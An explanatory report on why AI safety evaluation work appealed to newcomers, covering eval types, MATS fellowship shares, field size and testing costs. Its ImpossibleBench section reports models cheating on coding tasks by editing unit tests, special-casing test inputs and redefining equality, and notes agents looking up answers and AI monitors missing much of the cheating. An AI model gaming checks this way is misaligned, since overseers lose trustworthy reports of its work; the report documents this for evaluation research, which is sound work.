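# Why evaluation work appealed to early-career AI safety researchers

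## What is evaluation work, and what did newcomers need from a first project?

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In evaluation work, one branch of the field, people build and run tests of what AI models can do and what they tend to do. From 2022 on, many newcomers to AI safety chose this branch, including engineers from other fields. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that about a third of that summer's final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations.

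*A Starter Guide For Evals*, which Apollo Research shared with participants in a November 2023 hackathon, describes an evaluation, or eval, as a systematic measurement of some property of an AI system. Measurement alone does not make a model safer. Apollo Research compares evals to testing in a pandemic, which cures nobody but helps people make better decisions. A test of behaviour also covers only a small fraction of the inputs a model could meet, so a good result reduces uncertainty without removing it.

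### The kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers give it every help to succeed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, in which a capability is something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". Much of the work is in meeting that last condition. A model can fail a task because the prompt confused it, it lacked a tool or it refused, and such failures don't show that it lacks the ability. Testers therefore try to bring out the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. A test for an ability that could cause serious harm, such as hacking, is called a dangerous capability evaluation.

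A propensity evaluation, which Apollo Research calls an alignment evaluation, measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A model might be able to design a new virus and yet never do so, and a tester who measured only the ability would miss this. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more of a capability never hurts, but a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. The $30 bet pays best on average, at $15, so a reckless model and an over-cautious one both choose wrongly. In the usual statistical model of a test, the chance of success rises with ability along an S-shaped curve. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so the result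 peaks at the right amount of caution.

Testers also differ in how they look for a property. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and it supports a claim about how often a behaviour occurs under given conditions. In red-teaming, the tester tries one approach after another to find out whether a model can produce the behaviour at all, and a success is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Apollo Research advises people designing a benchmark to interact with the model as little as possible, to avoid fitting the tasks to one system's quirks, whereas a red-teamer has to interact with the model extensively. Usage varies, and NAAIMES (2026), a network of national AI institutes, reserves "red-team testing" for adversarial probing that looks for vulnerabilities.

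The last distinction is how much the model gets to do. In a question-and-answer evaluation, the model replies once. In an agentic evaluation, it acts over many steps with tools. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, contains simple examples of both. One of its question-and-answer items is about how to store passwords securely, and a second model checks the reply against a reference answer that recommends strong hashing with salt. The agentic example is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model works inside an isolated Linux machine to find a hidden string of text. It runs shell commands and Python code, sees the output and tries again, with a limit of three attempts and 30 messages.

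The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It often causes trouble. NAAIMES leaves agentic evaluations out of its general guidance partly because designing the scaffold and setting up the isolated machine raise problems of their own.

One test can combine these features. The capture-the-flag exercise is an agentic benchmark of a capability, and the example below is one of a propensity.

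### One small evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation project has seven steps: choose a property, write tasks, build the scaffold, run models, score the results, read the transcripts and report. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that the US standards agency NIST announced in January 2026, groups the same work into three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) covered all seven steps with a few hundred tasks.

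They chose to evaluate a model's tendency to cheat when it writes code. Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. A model that has to make the tests pass can solve the problem or tamper with the tests. One developer had complained that an AI assistant deleted the file containing the failing tests.

Zhong and colleagues built the tasks from two existing benchmarks, taking programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and real faults in large software projects from SWE-bench. They had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. In one puzzle, for example, the correct count is 2 but the altered test requires 3. Some alterations didn't work as intended, so for SWE-bench they ran both the known correct solution and an empty one against each altered test,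 and discarded every task that either solution passed. This left 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench. Each task has two versions, one with a single wrong value and one with two tests that contradict each other.

They built their scaffolds from scratch to keep control over them. The minimal scaffold for the puzzles is little more than a loop in which the model submits code, is told which tests failed and submits again. The full scaffold adds a shell, Python and a text editor. They then ran eight leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-Coder.

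Scoring was easy because the tasks were designed to be impossible, so any pass counted as cheating and nobody had to judge individual answers. The score is the cheating rate, the share of impossible tasks that a model passes. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single wrong value, and on 2.9% of the puzzles altered in the same way.

A transcript is the full record of what the model received, wrote and did. When Zhong and colleagues read theirs, they found four ways of cheating. Some models edited the tests despite explicit instructions not to. Some wrote code that recognised the test and returned the output needed to pass, or that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. Some redefined equality so that an object counted as equal to any text. The cheating rates don't show that the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5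 and o3 used all four methods.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody should trust an agent's benchmark score until someone has examined the transcripts. They collected cases in which agents looked up the answers online, and others in which a fault in the scoring code made a model look about 16% worse than it was. They also studied a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused nearly a 50% underestimate of how reliably agents succeeded over repeated attempts. A second model can do part of the reading, but it misses some problems. Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks.

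The last part of evaluation work is the report. Zhong and colleagues released their tasks and code and reported how much the results changed with the set-up. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, giving the model the option to stop and call for a human cut it from 54% to 9%. A cheating rate therefore describes a model under a particular prompt and scaffold, but a reader who sees only the headline number can easily mistake it for a fixed trait.

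Few people go through the steps once and in order. Apollo Research advises beginners to "just measure something and iterate". This means playing with a model until they find a crude way to measure the behaviour, making that measure rigorous, looking for its weaknesses and repeating the process.

### Employers and other research areas

A newcomer to evaluations would have known a handful of employers. METR, a non-profit, assesses whether the most advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. Apollo Research tests such systems mainly for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission. UK AISI, the maker of Inspect, tests models for the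 British government. Large developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have teams that test their own models.

Evaluation work competed with other kinds of research for newcomers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.

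### What stood in a newcomer's way

MATS surveyed its fellows at the start and end of each programme, and the results give an unusually concrete picture of what newcomers lacked. The fellows were already a highly selected group. Of the 461 people who applied for summer 2023, 69 entered the opening training phase, and 60 went on to do research under 15 mentors. Mentors often had only an hour or two a week for technical discussion with fellows, and Rocket and colleagues described mentor time as the programme's main constraint. They preferred to risk rejecting a strong applicant than to risk admitting a weak one. The following winter the programme took 15% of 429 applicants. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 95% of mentors would have had to take time from their own projects to supervise one more fellow.

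Funding also limited the number of places. For the winter round, MATS and its partner AI Safety Support lowered the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more fellows, but MATS still could not admit as many as the mentors wanted. Over the winter programme, funding became a more common obstacle for the fellows themselves, and by the end it was the second most common. Still, of the 42 fellows who asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, to pay for an extension of their projects, 30 succeeded.

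MATS asked fellows what they felt stood between them and a successful career in AI safety research. Both cohorts named their publication record most often, with 75% citing it at the end of the summer 2023 programme and over 60% at the end of the winter 2023-24 programme. That share rose during the summer programme and fell during the winter one. Rocket and colleagues suspect that winter fellows aimed more deliberately at publishable work, while summer fellows more often changed direction or did work they could not publish.

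These are fellows' own impressions, which may not match what employers looked for. The fellows also had a mentor and a stipend. Applicants whom MATS turned away had to find both elsewhere and probably faced larger obstacles. Winter mentors thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, so lack of ability does not seem to have been the main obstacle, at least inside the programme.

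A publication could also be modest. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a later survey of former fellows, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. Many newcomers, then, produced their first public work with the help of a programme, and people without a place had to produce theirs some other way.

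A first project suited a newcomer in this position if they could begin it with little supervision, pay for it from a small grant or savings, and finish with something to show. People who recommended evaluations to newcomers gave four reasons: evaluations needed little computing power, gave quick results that outsiders could understand and judge, were relevant to policy, and called for skills that many engineers already had.

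## How many newcomers chose evaluations, and how far did training programmes decide it?

In three MATS cohorts between 2023 and 2025, evaluations made up about a fifth to a third of the work. They were among the three largest research areas each time but the largest only once, and their share depended heavily on who was mentoring. MATS is the best-documented programme, and it was big enough to affect the wider field, with about 60 fellows when the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. Rocket and colleagues worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could steer the field unintentionally.

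### The share of MATS fellows

The summer 2023 figure of about a third includes demonstrations as well as evaluations. A demonstration shows people that a model can do something dangerous, without necessarily measuring how often. About a fifth of that summer's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the step-by-step computation inside a neural network.

The order reversed in the next cohort. Ryan Kidd, a co-author of the winter 2023-24 retrospective, gave the breakdown in the comments on Rocket and colleagues' post. Of the 63 fellows, 44% worked on interpretability, 18% on evaluations or demonstrations and 17% on oversight or control. Control is research on safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. Another 8% worked on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a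 specification.

A year later, evaluations and interpretability had almost the same number of fellows. MATS's provisional numbers for winter 2024-25 sort 77 fellows by their mentor's research track: 24 in oversight and control, 18 in interpretability, 17 in evaluations, 10 in agency (which includes agent foundations) and 8 in governance.

| Cohort | What the percentages count | Evaluations | Interpretability | Oversight and control |
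| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About 33%, including demonstrations | About 20%, mechanistic only | No figure |
| Winter 2023-24 | Fellows | 18%, including demonstrations | 44% | 17% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Fellows, by mentor's track | 22% | 23% | 31% |

The share for evaluations falls from 33% to 18% between the first two rows, but the rows use different units. The summer figure counts projects, which could fall into several categories, while the winter figure counts people. Rocket and colleagues also counted the winter cohort's closing presentations, which gives some idea of how much the unit matters. Interpretability featured in 52% of the presentations, compared with 44% of fellows, and mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37% of the presentations. A change of unit can therefore move a share by about eight points. The fall in evaluations is larger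 than that, so some of it is probably real.

The mentors had also changed, with 16 of the 23 in the winter programme being new. Owain Evans, whose work with MATS fellows Kidd described as capability evaluations, mentored in the summer but not in the winter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, an interpretability mentor, mentored 10 of the 63 winter fellows, while about 11 people in total worked on evaluations and demonstrations that winter.

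The numbers are so small that one more evaluation mentor with three fellows would have raised the winter 2024-25 share by about three points. The categories also overlap. For example, MATS's *summer 2026* page describes Arthur Conmy's stream as evaluating interpretability techniques, partly by building benchmarks for them, so a fellow there could reasonably be counted under either evaluations or interpretability.

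Even if the share of fellows choosing evaluations had stayed constant, their number would have grown as MATS expanded. MATS (2025) had 98 fellows in summer 2025 and planned for 120 in summer 2026. That autumn it moved to three cohorts a year. By then it had also reorganised its categories. Evaluations are now part of an "Empirical" track, together with interpretability, control, scalable oversight, red-teaming and robustness. MATS defines this track by its method, hands-on experiments with real models, and calls it the most common entry point into technical AI safety research. Because the track combines all these fields, its size is a poor measure of how many fellows chose evaluations.

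### Evaluations in the field as a whole

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) offers a rough baseline for judging whether newcomers were unusually drawn to evaluations or just spread across the field in its existing proportions. McAleese estimated that 67 active organisations employed the equivalent of 604 full-time staff on technical AI safety. The three organisations in his "evals" category were UK AISI with 50, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19, which together made up about 17% of the total. His interpretability category had 122, or about 20%.

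The comparison is shaky because McAleese put each organisation in a single category. All 40 people at Anthropic went under interpretability, which would otherwise have 82. He put OpenAI's 15 under the safety of language models and Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous research. The large developers therefore add no one to the evaluation total, although they did such work. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, Google DeepMind had one safety team whose work included evaluations and threat models and another that covered control and alignment evaluations. The survey also lists a pilot exercise in alignment evaluation between Anthropic and OpenAI.

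There is also an error in the other direction, because the three evaluation organisations didn't only do evaluations. In a comment below the winter 2023-24 retrospective, Nanda named Apollo Research as one of the few places outside the big developers where a person could do mechanistic interpretability. McAleese separately lists 25 people in non-technical work at UK AISI, but they aren't included in the 604.

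The headcounts are also uncertain. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Readers thought his numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese had consistently revised his figures for past years upward since his 2022 count, and calculated that if the pattern continued, the present total would be too low by 50-100%. McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from including more organisations and partly from a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff. That assumption distorts the figures for past years more than the 2025 total.

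A second comparison is by number of papers. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 183 papers across its 12 evaluations subcategories. Red-teaming is the largest with 57, followed by capability evaluations with 34. Tests of autonomy and of deception have 13 each. There are 9 papers on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and 6 on chemical, biological and similar weapons. Without red-teaming, which many people would count as a separate activity, the total is 126.

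The whole review has about 800 links, according to its *Methodology* page, so evaluations make up at most 23% of it, or 16% without red-teaming. These are upper limits because the same paper can appear under several headings. But the review covers only what its compilers call technical AGI safety. It leaves out misuse and general capability evaluations, so a broader definition would add papers. The compilers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things somebody can already write a paper about. Evaluations suit that format well, while an area with few finished papers would look smaller than it is. The compilers gave evaluations a top-level section in 2025 because there were so many evaluations.

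These rough estimates are fairly close. Evaluations accounted for about 17% of staff, up to 23% of listed papers and, after summer 2023, 18-22% of MATS fellows. So newcomers at MATS do not seem to have chosen evaluations at a rate much above the area's share of the field. Summer 2023 may be an exception, though that figure counts projects, which makes it the hardest to compare. McAleese dates all three evaluation organisations to 2023 (METR's work began earlier), so the area had reached this size within a few years.

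### How MATS decided which places to offer

MATS chose its mentors first. Candidates then applied to particular mentors, who set their own tests and chose their own fellows. Rocket and colleagues defend this order by arguing that mentors can best judge who can contribute to their projects. Choosing mentors first largely settled the number of places in each research area before any fellows were chosen.

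For winter 2023-24, MATS's leadership assessed potential mentors on how much their research would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it could open up a new line of work, even if it was unlikely to succeed. The leadership also considered each person's experience and what they would do without MATS, and tried to judge how supporting them would affect the wider field. When it then divided up the places, an experienced mentor might get four before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow might take priority over an established mentor's eighth.

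Rocket and colleagues explain that funding limited the number of places, and that this funding depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. MATS had also acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped its list of mentors for summer 2023, although it largely shared those preferences. It said it had turned down only about two people who offered to mentor that summer. The one-third share for evaluations and demonstrations therefore depended a good deal on which researchers were willing to mentor, as well as on what MATS or its funders wanted.

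After winter 2023-24, MATS decided it had too much interpretability research. Rocket and colleagues announced that the next programme would have proportionally less mechanistic interpretability and more evaluations, scalable oversight and control. By winter 2024-25, MATS had far more potential mentors to choose from. 87 people applied, and together they asked for 223 fellows when the programme expected to take 80. MATS brought in 12 outside advisers to rate the mentor applicants from 1 to 10. It generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more and chose among those between 5 and 7 partly to keep the research varied.

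Applicants' chances of becoming mentors varied a lot between areas. MATS accepted 8 of the 14 people who applied to mentor in evaluations and 11 of the 18 in oversight and control, but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability. The panel of advisers doesn't look weighted towards evaluations. Six of the 12 worked on some kind of interpretability, five on alignment evaluations or demonstrations, and six on control or red-teaming, with many working in more than one area. Still, the result went in the direction MATS had announced.

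Interpretability's share of fellows fell from 44% in winter 2023-24 to 23% a year later. Evaluations gained only about four points, while oversight and control gained 14. The categories differ slightly between the two years, so the exact changes mean little, but a fall this large fits what MATS said it would do. The fall doesn't show that newcomers had lost half their interest in interpretability.

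The mentor's influence continued after admission. In winter 2023-24 the most common arrangement was for mentors to shape a fellow's research, and some assigned the topic or offered a list. The evaluation streams of later cohorts worked similarly. MATS's *Megan Kinniment* page describes a stream led by a METR researcher who gives fellows a list of possible projects and also lets them propose their own. One suggested project is to improve METR's agents with further training and better scaffolds, to rule out that a small effort would produce a big jump in ability. Models judge their own solutions badly, and in another project fellows would investigate whether a test of that judgement could stand in for METR's full set of tasks, which would make testing much shorter. A third is to build tests that give a model the chance to sabotage a product or evade monitoring.

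Several other streams covered neighbouring ground:

- Sydney Von Arx, who had worked at METR, offered a stream in which fellows train models to misbehave under conditions that take real thought to recognise, and then find out which detection methods catch them. MATS's *Sydney Von Arx* page gives the goal as an alignment evaluation that testers can run on real models.
- Coz Ududec's stream was about measurement itself. The projects on MATS's *Coz Ududec* page include forecasting when a model will cross a capability threshold and measuring partial progress on tasks that models still fail.
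- Michael Chen's stream combined dangerous capability evaluations with the safety policies of AI companies. MATS's *Michael Chen* page also suggests work on European and Californian regulation.
- One summer 2026 stream built realistic benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity. Its mentors assigned the direction of the project and left fellows free to decide how to carry it out.

Newcomers who chose evaluations could do very different kinds of work, from statistics to regulation. This variety probably helped the area appeal to more people. It also means that a single percentage for newcomers who chose evaluations combines people who may have had little in common.

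### Bootcamps, hackathons and volunteering

MATS took people who were already close to doing research. Others came across evaluations earlier, in courses and open events, where the organisers' choices mattered differently.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- to five-week bootcamp in London that teaches the programming side of AI safety research. Its first courses covered the basics of neural networks, interpretability and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In autumn 2024 it added a week on evaluating language models. Participants begin with threat modelling, which means describing how a model might cause harm and choosing a measurable property that would give warning of it. They write multiple-choice questions to test for that property, use a language model to generate and filter many more, and run the finished set in Inspect. They then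 work on agents, and one exercise is to build an agent that plays the Wikipedia game, where players get from one article to another by following links.

ARENA's evaluations week takes participants through most of a small evaluation project, including a simple scaffold. Everyone on the course studies evaluations, whatever brought them there, so attending doesn't show that they prefer the subject. The week may create that preference, though, because someone who has just built a working test has an obvious next project. ARENA also publishes its exercises online, so people who never attended have the same opportunity.

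Hackathons required even less commitment. Apart Research, which organises short research contests, ran an evaluations hackathon with Apollo Research in November 2023. Teams had a weekend to try an idea and write it up, and they didn't need a mentor to select them first. People who had been rejected by MATS, or had never applied, could find out whether the work suited them.

Volunteers could also contribute to Inspect Evals, the public collection of tests that run on Inspect. UK AISI set it up with Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute. Contributors usually took a benchmark from a published paper, rewrote it to run in Inspect, compared the scores with those in the paper and submitted the code for review. Arcadia Impact organised groups of volunteer engineers to do this. The benchmark's designers had already chosen what to measure and written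 the tasks, so volunteers could start without a research idea of their own. That removed one of the harder steps of a first project, but it also gave them less practice in deciding what was worth measuring.

Other fellowships also affected the supply of places. While MATS ran its winter 2023-24 programme, Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship and a programme for visiting researchers. Some MATS mentors told Rocket and colleagues that they would have mentored elsewhere if they had not been at MATS. The programmes drew on the same small group of senior researchers, so a fall in evaluations work at one could simply mean that a mentor had gone to another.

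ERA, another fellowship, allocated its places very differently from MATS. A commenter on the winter retrospective who worked in AI policy said that two-thirds of ERA's fellows would focus on governance or technical governance. Technical governance applies technical skills to policy problems and can include evaluations. Newcomers with the same interests might have ended up in different research areas at ERA and MATS because of the places each programme offered.

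### What applicants asked for

If every research area has more good applicants than places, each area's share of fellows will match its share of places, whatever the applicants preferred. MATS was close to that situation. In winter 2023-24, the least selective mentor accepted only 33% of applicants and the most selective 2.6%. Demand still had a marginal effect because mentors could leave places empty. One mentor in summer 2023 took nobody because no application met the required standard.

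The policy commenter made a similar point about MATS. He argued that its fellows' interests were a product of how the programme selected people, "not an immutable characteristic of the world", and he wanted MATS to use selection to bring in more governance work. Kidd answered that the programme had tried. MATS had approached 25 governance and policy researchers before its 2024 programmes and received seven new expressions of interest. Kidd's reply suggests that programmes could not offer whatever mix they liked, because finding new mentors in a neglected area was much harder than turning mentors away.

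Applications are better evidence than enrolments of what newcomers wanted. Some figures for summer 2026 appear in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data on a website separate from MATS's own. About 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. Those who passed the early screening chose which streams to apply to, and each stream then ranked the applicants it wanted. *Stream–applicant matching*, part of the same analysis, counts 1,059 people at the stage of choosing streams.

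In *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, another part of the analysis, 699 of the 1,059 people (about two-thirds) applied to at least one stream on dangerous capability evaluations. That was more than the 627 who applied to control and oversight or the 604 who applied to interpretability.

That lead is weaker than it looks. There were 11 evaluation streams and only 8 interpretability streams, so applicants had more chances to find an evaluation stream they liked. The interpretability count also leaves out Nanda's stream, which selected its fellows separately. MATS let people apply to any number of streams within a track. Counting each person once per area, the three areas drew 1,930 applicants, an average of nearly two areas per person. Many people evidently saw evaluations as one acceptable option among several.

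Interpretability was also slightly harder to get into. Its streams ranked 6.8% of their applicants, against 8.6% for evaluations and 9.4% for control and oversight. Low rates can come from high standards as well as high demand, but I see no sign here that evaluation places were the most contested. I would not put much weight on differences of two or three points.

What fellows wanted to do after the fellowship is harder to establish. Before the winter 2023-24 career fair, 23 fellows said which organisations they most wanted to meet. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top, ahead of METR and the government institutes. In the discussion below Rocket and colleagues' post, Kidd explained that most of the cohort worked on subjects whose leading teams were at those companies. He added that fellows seemed to like the idea of a career at an evaluation organisation but wanted to continue the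 research they had started, having got through a demanding selection process to do it.

On that account, a first placement partly creates the later preference. Someone who joined an interpretability stream because it had a place might well call themselves an interpretability researcher a year later. The same could happen with evaluations, and growth in the area would then lead to more growth without any change in what newcomers wanted at the start. The MATS survey of alumni from its first four cohorts found that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those staying in research. But only 46% of the alumni answered, and the survey does not compare their interests with the streams they had been in.

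Some newcomers may have found evaluations unattractive, despite the quick results and the link to policy. Kidd suggested that people entering AI safety often want to take on the central problem themselves, and may see evaluations and policy as "passing the buck" to whoever has to solve alignment. He offered this as a guess and partly as a caricature, but he had often heard people in the field disparage strategies that mainly buy time.

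The most direct measure of preference would be applicants' first choices, broken down by research area. The summer 2026 figures cover applicants' choices but lack that breakdown. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 went to the stream they had ranked first and 26 to their second or third choice. Another 24, more than a fifth of the cohort, went to their fourth choice or lower, and 18 went to a stream they had not ranked, often because they had submitted no ranking. A fourth choice may still be in the same area as a first choice, so these figures don't show how many people ended up in evaluations after hoping for something else.

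## How much computing power and money did an evaluation project need?

A small question-and-answer evaluation costs a few dollars, which most newcomers can pay themselves. An agentic evaluation of several leading models can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and timing people on the same tasks can add more than $100,000 in wages. Evaluations were cheap to start in 2023 and many still are, but the longest and most demanding tests now cost more than an individual can afford.

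### Why early evaluations were cheap

Evaluators test models that somebody else has already trained, so they don't pay for the training. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million. The developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets the evaluator's program send text and receive a reply. The evaluator needs a laptop and an account, and pays by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. Apollo Research suggested that beginners try their first measurements in OpenAI's playground, a web page for experimenting with prompts, so they could start before writing any code.

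Some evaluations involve training. Apollo Research lists fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) as a useful skill for evaluators, because a malicious user could fine-tune a model to bring out a harmful ability. A beginner could leave this for a later project.

For tests that only use an API, a simple formula gives the cost:

cost = tasks × models × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

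Two invented examples show how much the result can vary. Both assume a price of $5 per million tokens.

- A tester puts 500 questions once to each of 5 models, at 1,000 tokens per question. This uses 2.5 million tokens and costs about $12.50.
- A tester gives 5 models 5 attempts each at 100 agentic tasks, at 2 million tokens per attempt. This uses 5 billion tokens and costs about $25,000.

Both tests consist of 2,500 attempts. The agentic test costs 2,000 times as much only because each attempt is 2,000 times as long.

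The actual bill depends on the kinds of tokens used. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page lists a price of $4 per million tokens for text the model reads and $20 for text it writes. That averages $5 if the model reads 15 tokens for every one it writes, so short questions with long answers would cost more per token. Agentic tests can cost much less than the flat price suggests, because the scaffold usually resends the whole transcript at every step and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reread stored text. If 90% of the tokens in the agentic example were stored text, 8% were new input and 2% were output, the bill on Opus 5.5 would be about $4,500, excluding any charge for storing the text.

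Question sets can also qualify for a discount. According to CloudZero, a company that helps businesses track their cloud spending, Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers. An agentic test can't easily use the discount, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

Early evaluations were cheap only if they were small. Stanford's HELM, a 2022 project that put 30 models through 42 sets of tests, cost roughly $100,000, according to Hugging Face. API charges for a single model ranged from $85 to $10,926. Later researchers found they could cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A newcomer with a few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore learn a good deal,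 though with more sampling error than a large project.

### How costs rose as tests became longer

Even question-and-answer tests became more expensive to run when developers released reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives figures from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Testing OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks cost $2,767. The model produced more than 44 million tokens, compared with about 5.5 million for the older GPT-4o on the same benchmarks.

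*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had dropped, but the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, partly because testers had moved on to larger models.

Agentic tests raised costs further. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report spending about $40,000 to test 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. That paid for 21,730 attempts, at an average of less than $2 each. Most of the benchmarks had only short tasks by the standards of 2026. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses the leaderboard's cost records and gives a median of about $800 to test one agent on eight of the benchmarks.

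The cost of a run varies widely. The figures below come from Hugging Face, which counts one run as one agent attempting every task in the benchmark once.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 repairs to real software | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Research questions that need web searches and other tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
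| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replications of 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The most expensive run of a benchmark costs several hundred times as much as the cheapest. Much of the difference comes from the choice of model. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold also affects the cost, and spending more doesn't reliably improve the score. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. Newcomers can therefore save a lot of money by choosing their model and scaffold carefully.

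MLE-Bench and PaperBench are expensive because the agent has to train models or run experiments, so the tester also pays for specialised chips. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that leaves out running the code, partly because many groups could not afford the full one, but the reduced version still costs about $4,200.

All these prices are for one run, and agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating the leaderboard's tests eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Developing a new agent or benchmark also takes many runs. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running a leading model once through SWE-bench Verified, a larger set of software repairs, costs several hundred dollars, and that one run through a version with images costs up to about $2,200. It proposes predicting from the early steps whether an attempt will succeed, so that the tester can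 stop it and save the remaining tokens. Another method, keeping only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30–70% of the time, cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5, far less than the savings on question sets.

### Why larger budgets began to matter

A tester can limit the cost of an evaluation by capping the number of tokens an agent may use. UK AISI reported in March 2026 that extra tokens had rarely changed results until recently, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, however, leading models had been able to make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget in cybersecurity tests.

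In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated how much a low token cap understates agents' ability on short hacking exercises. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, a leading model had an estimated 80% success rate on exercises that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it had the same success rate on exercises that would take about 14 hours. At $5 per million tokens, the price used above, the larger budget raises the maximum cost of a single attempt from $12.50 to $250.

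The same researchers found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. The relationship is loose, and they have only tested it on software and hacking tasks. On a health benchmark, the models stopped improving within their usual token budgets. Kapoor and colleagues had found that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of their runs, but they used older models and varied how much a model thinks, while UK AISI varied how long an agent could keep working.

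*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper behind part of UK AISI's findings, argues that testers should report scores over a large range of budgets. Testing at the top of that range can be expensive. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, an AI agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI says that many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per task, but one attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a smaller program, a toolkit for biologists, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks that job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, so the model was cheap compared with a salary, but still expensive for someone who needs dozens of such attempts to produce one result.

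### People, machines and engineering time

The biggest cost in evaluation work may be paying people. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length is defined by how long a skilled person takes, so people have to do the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Nearly half of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks failed.

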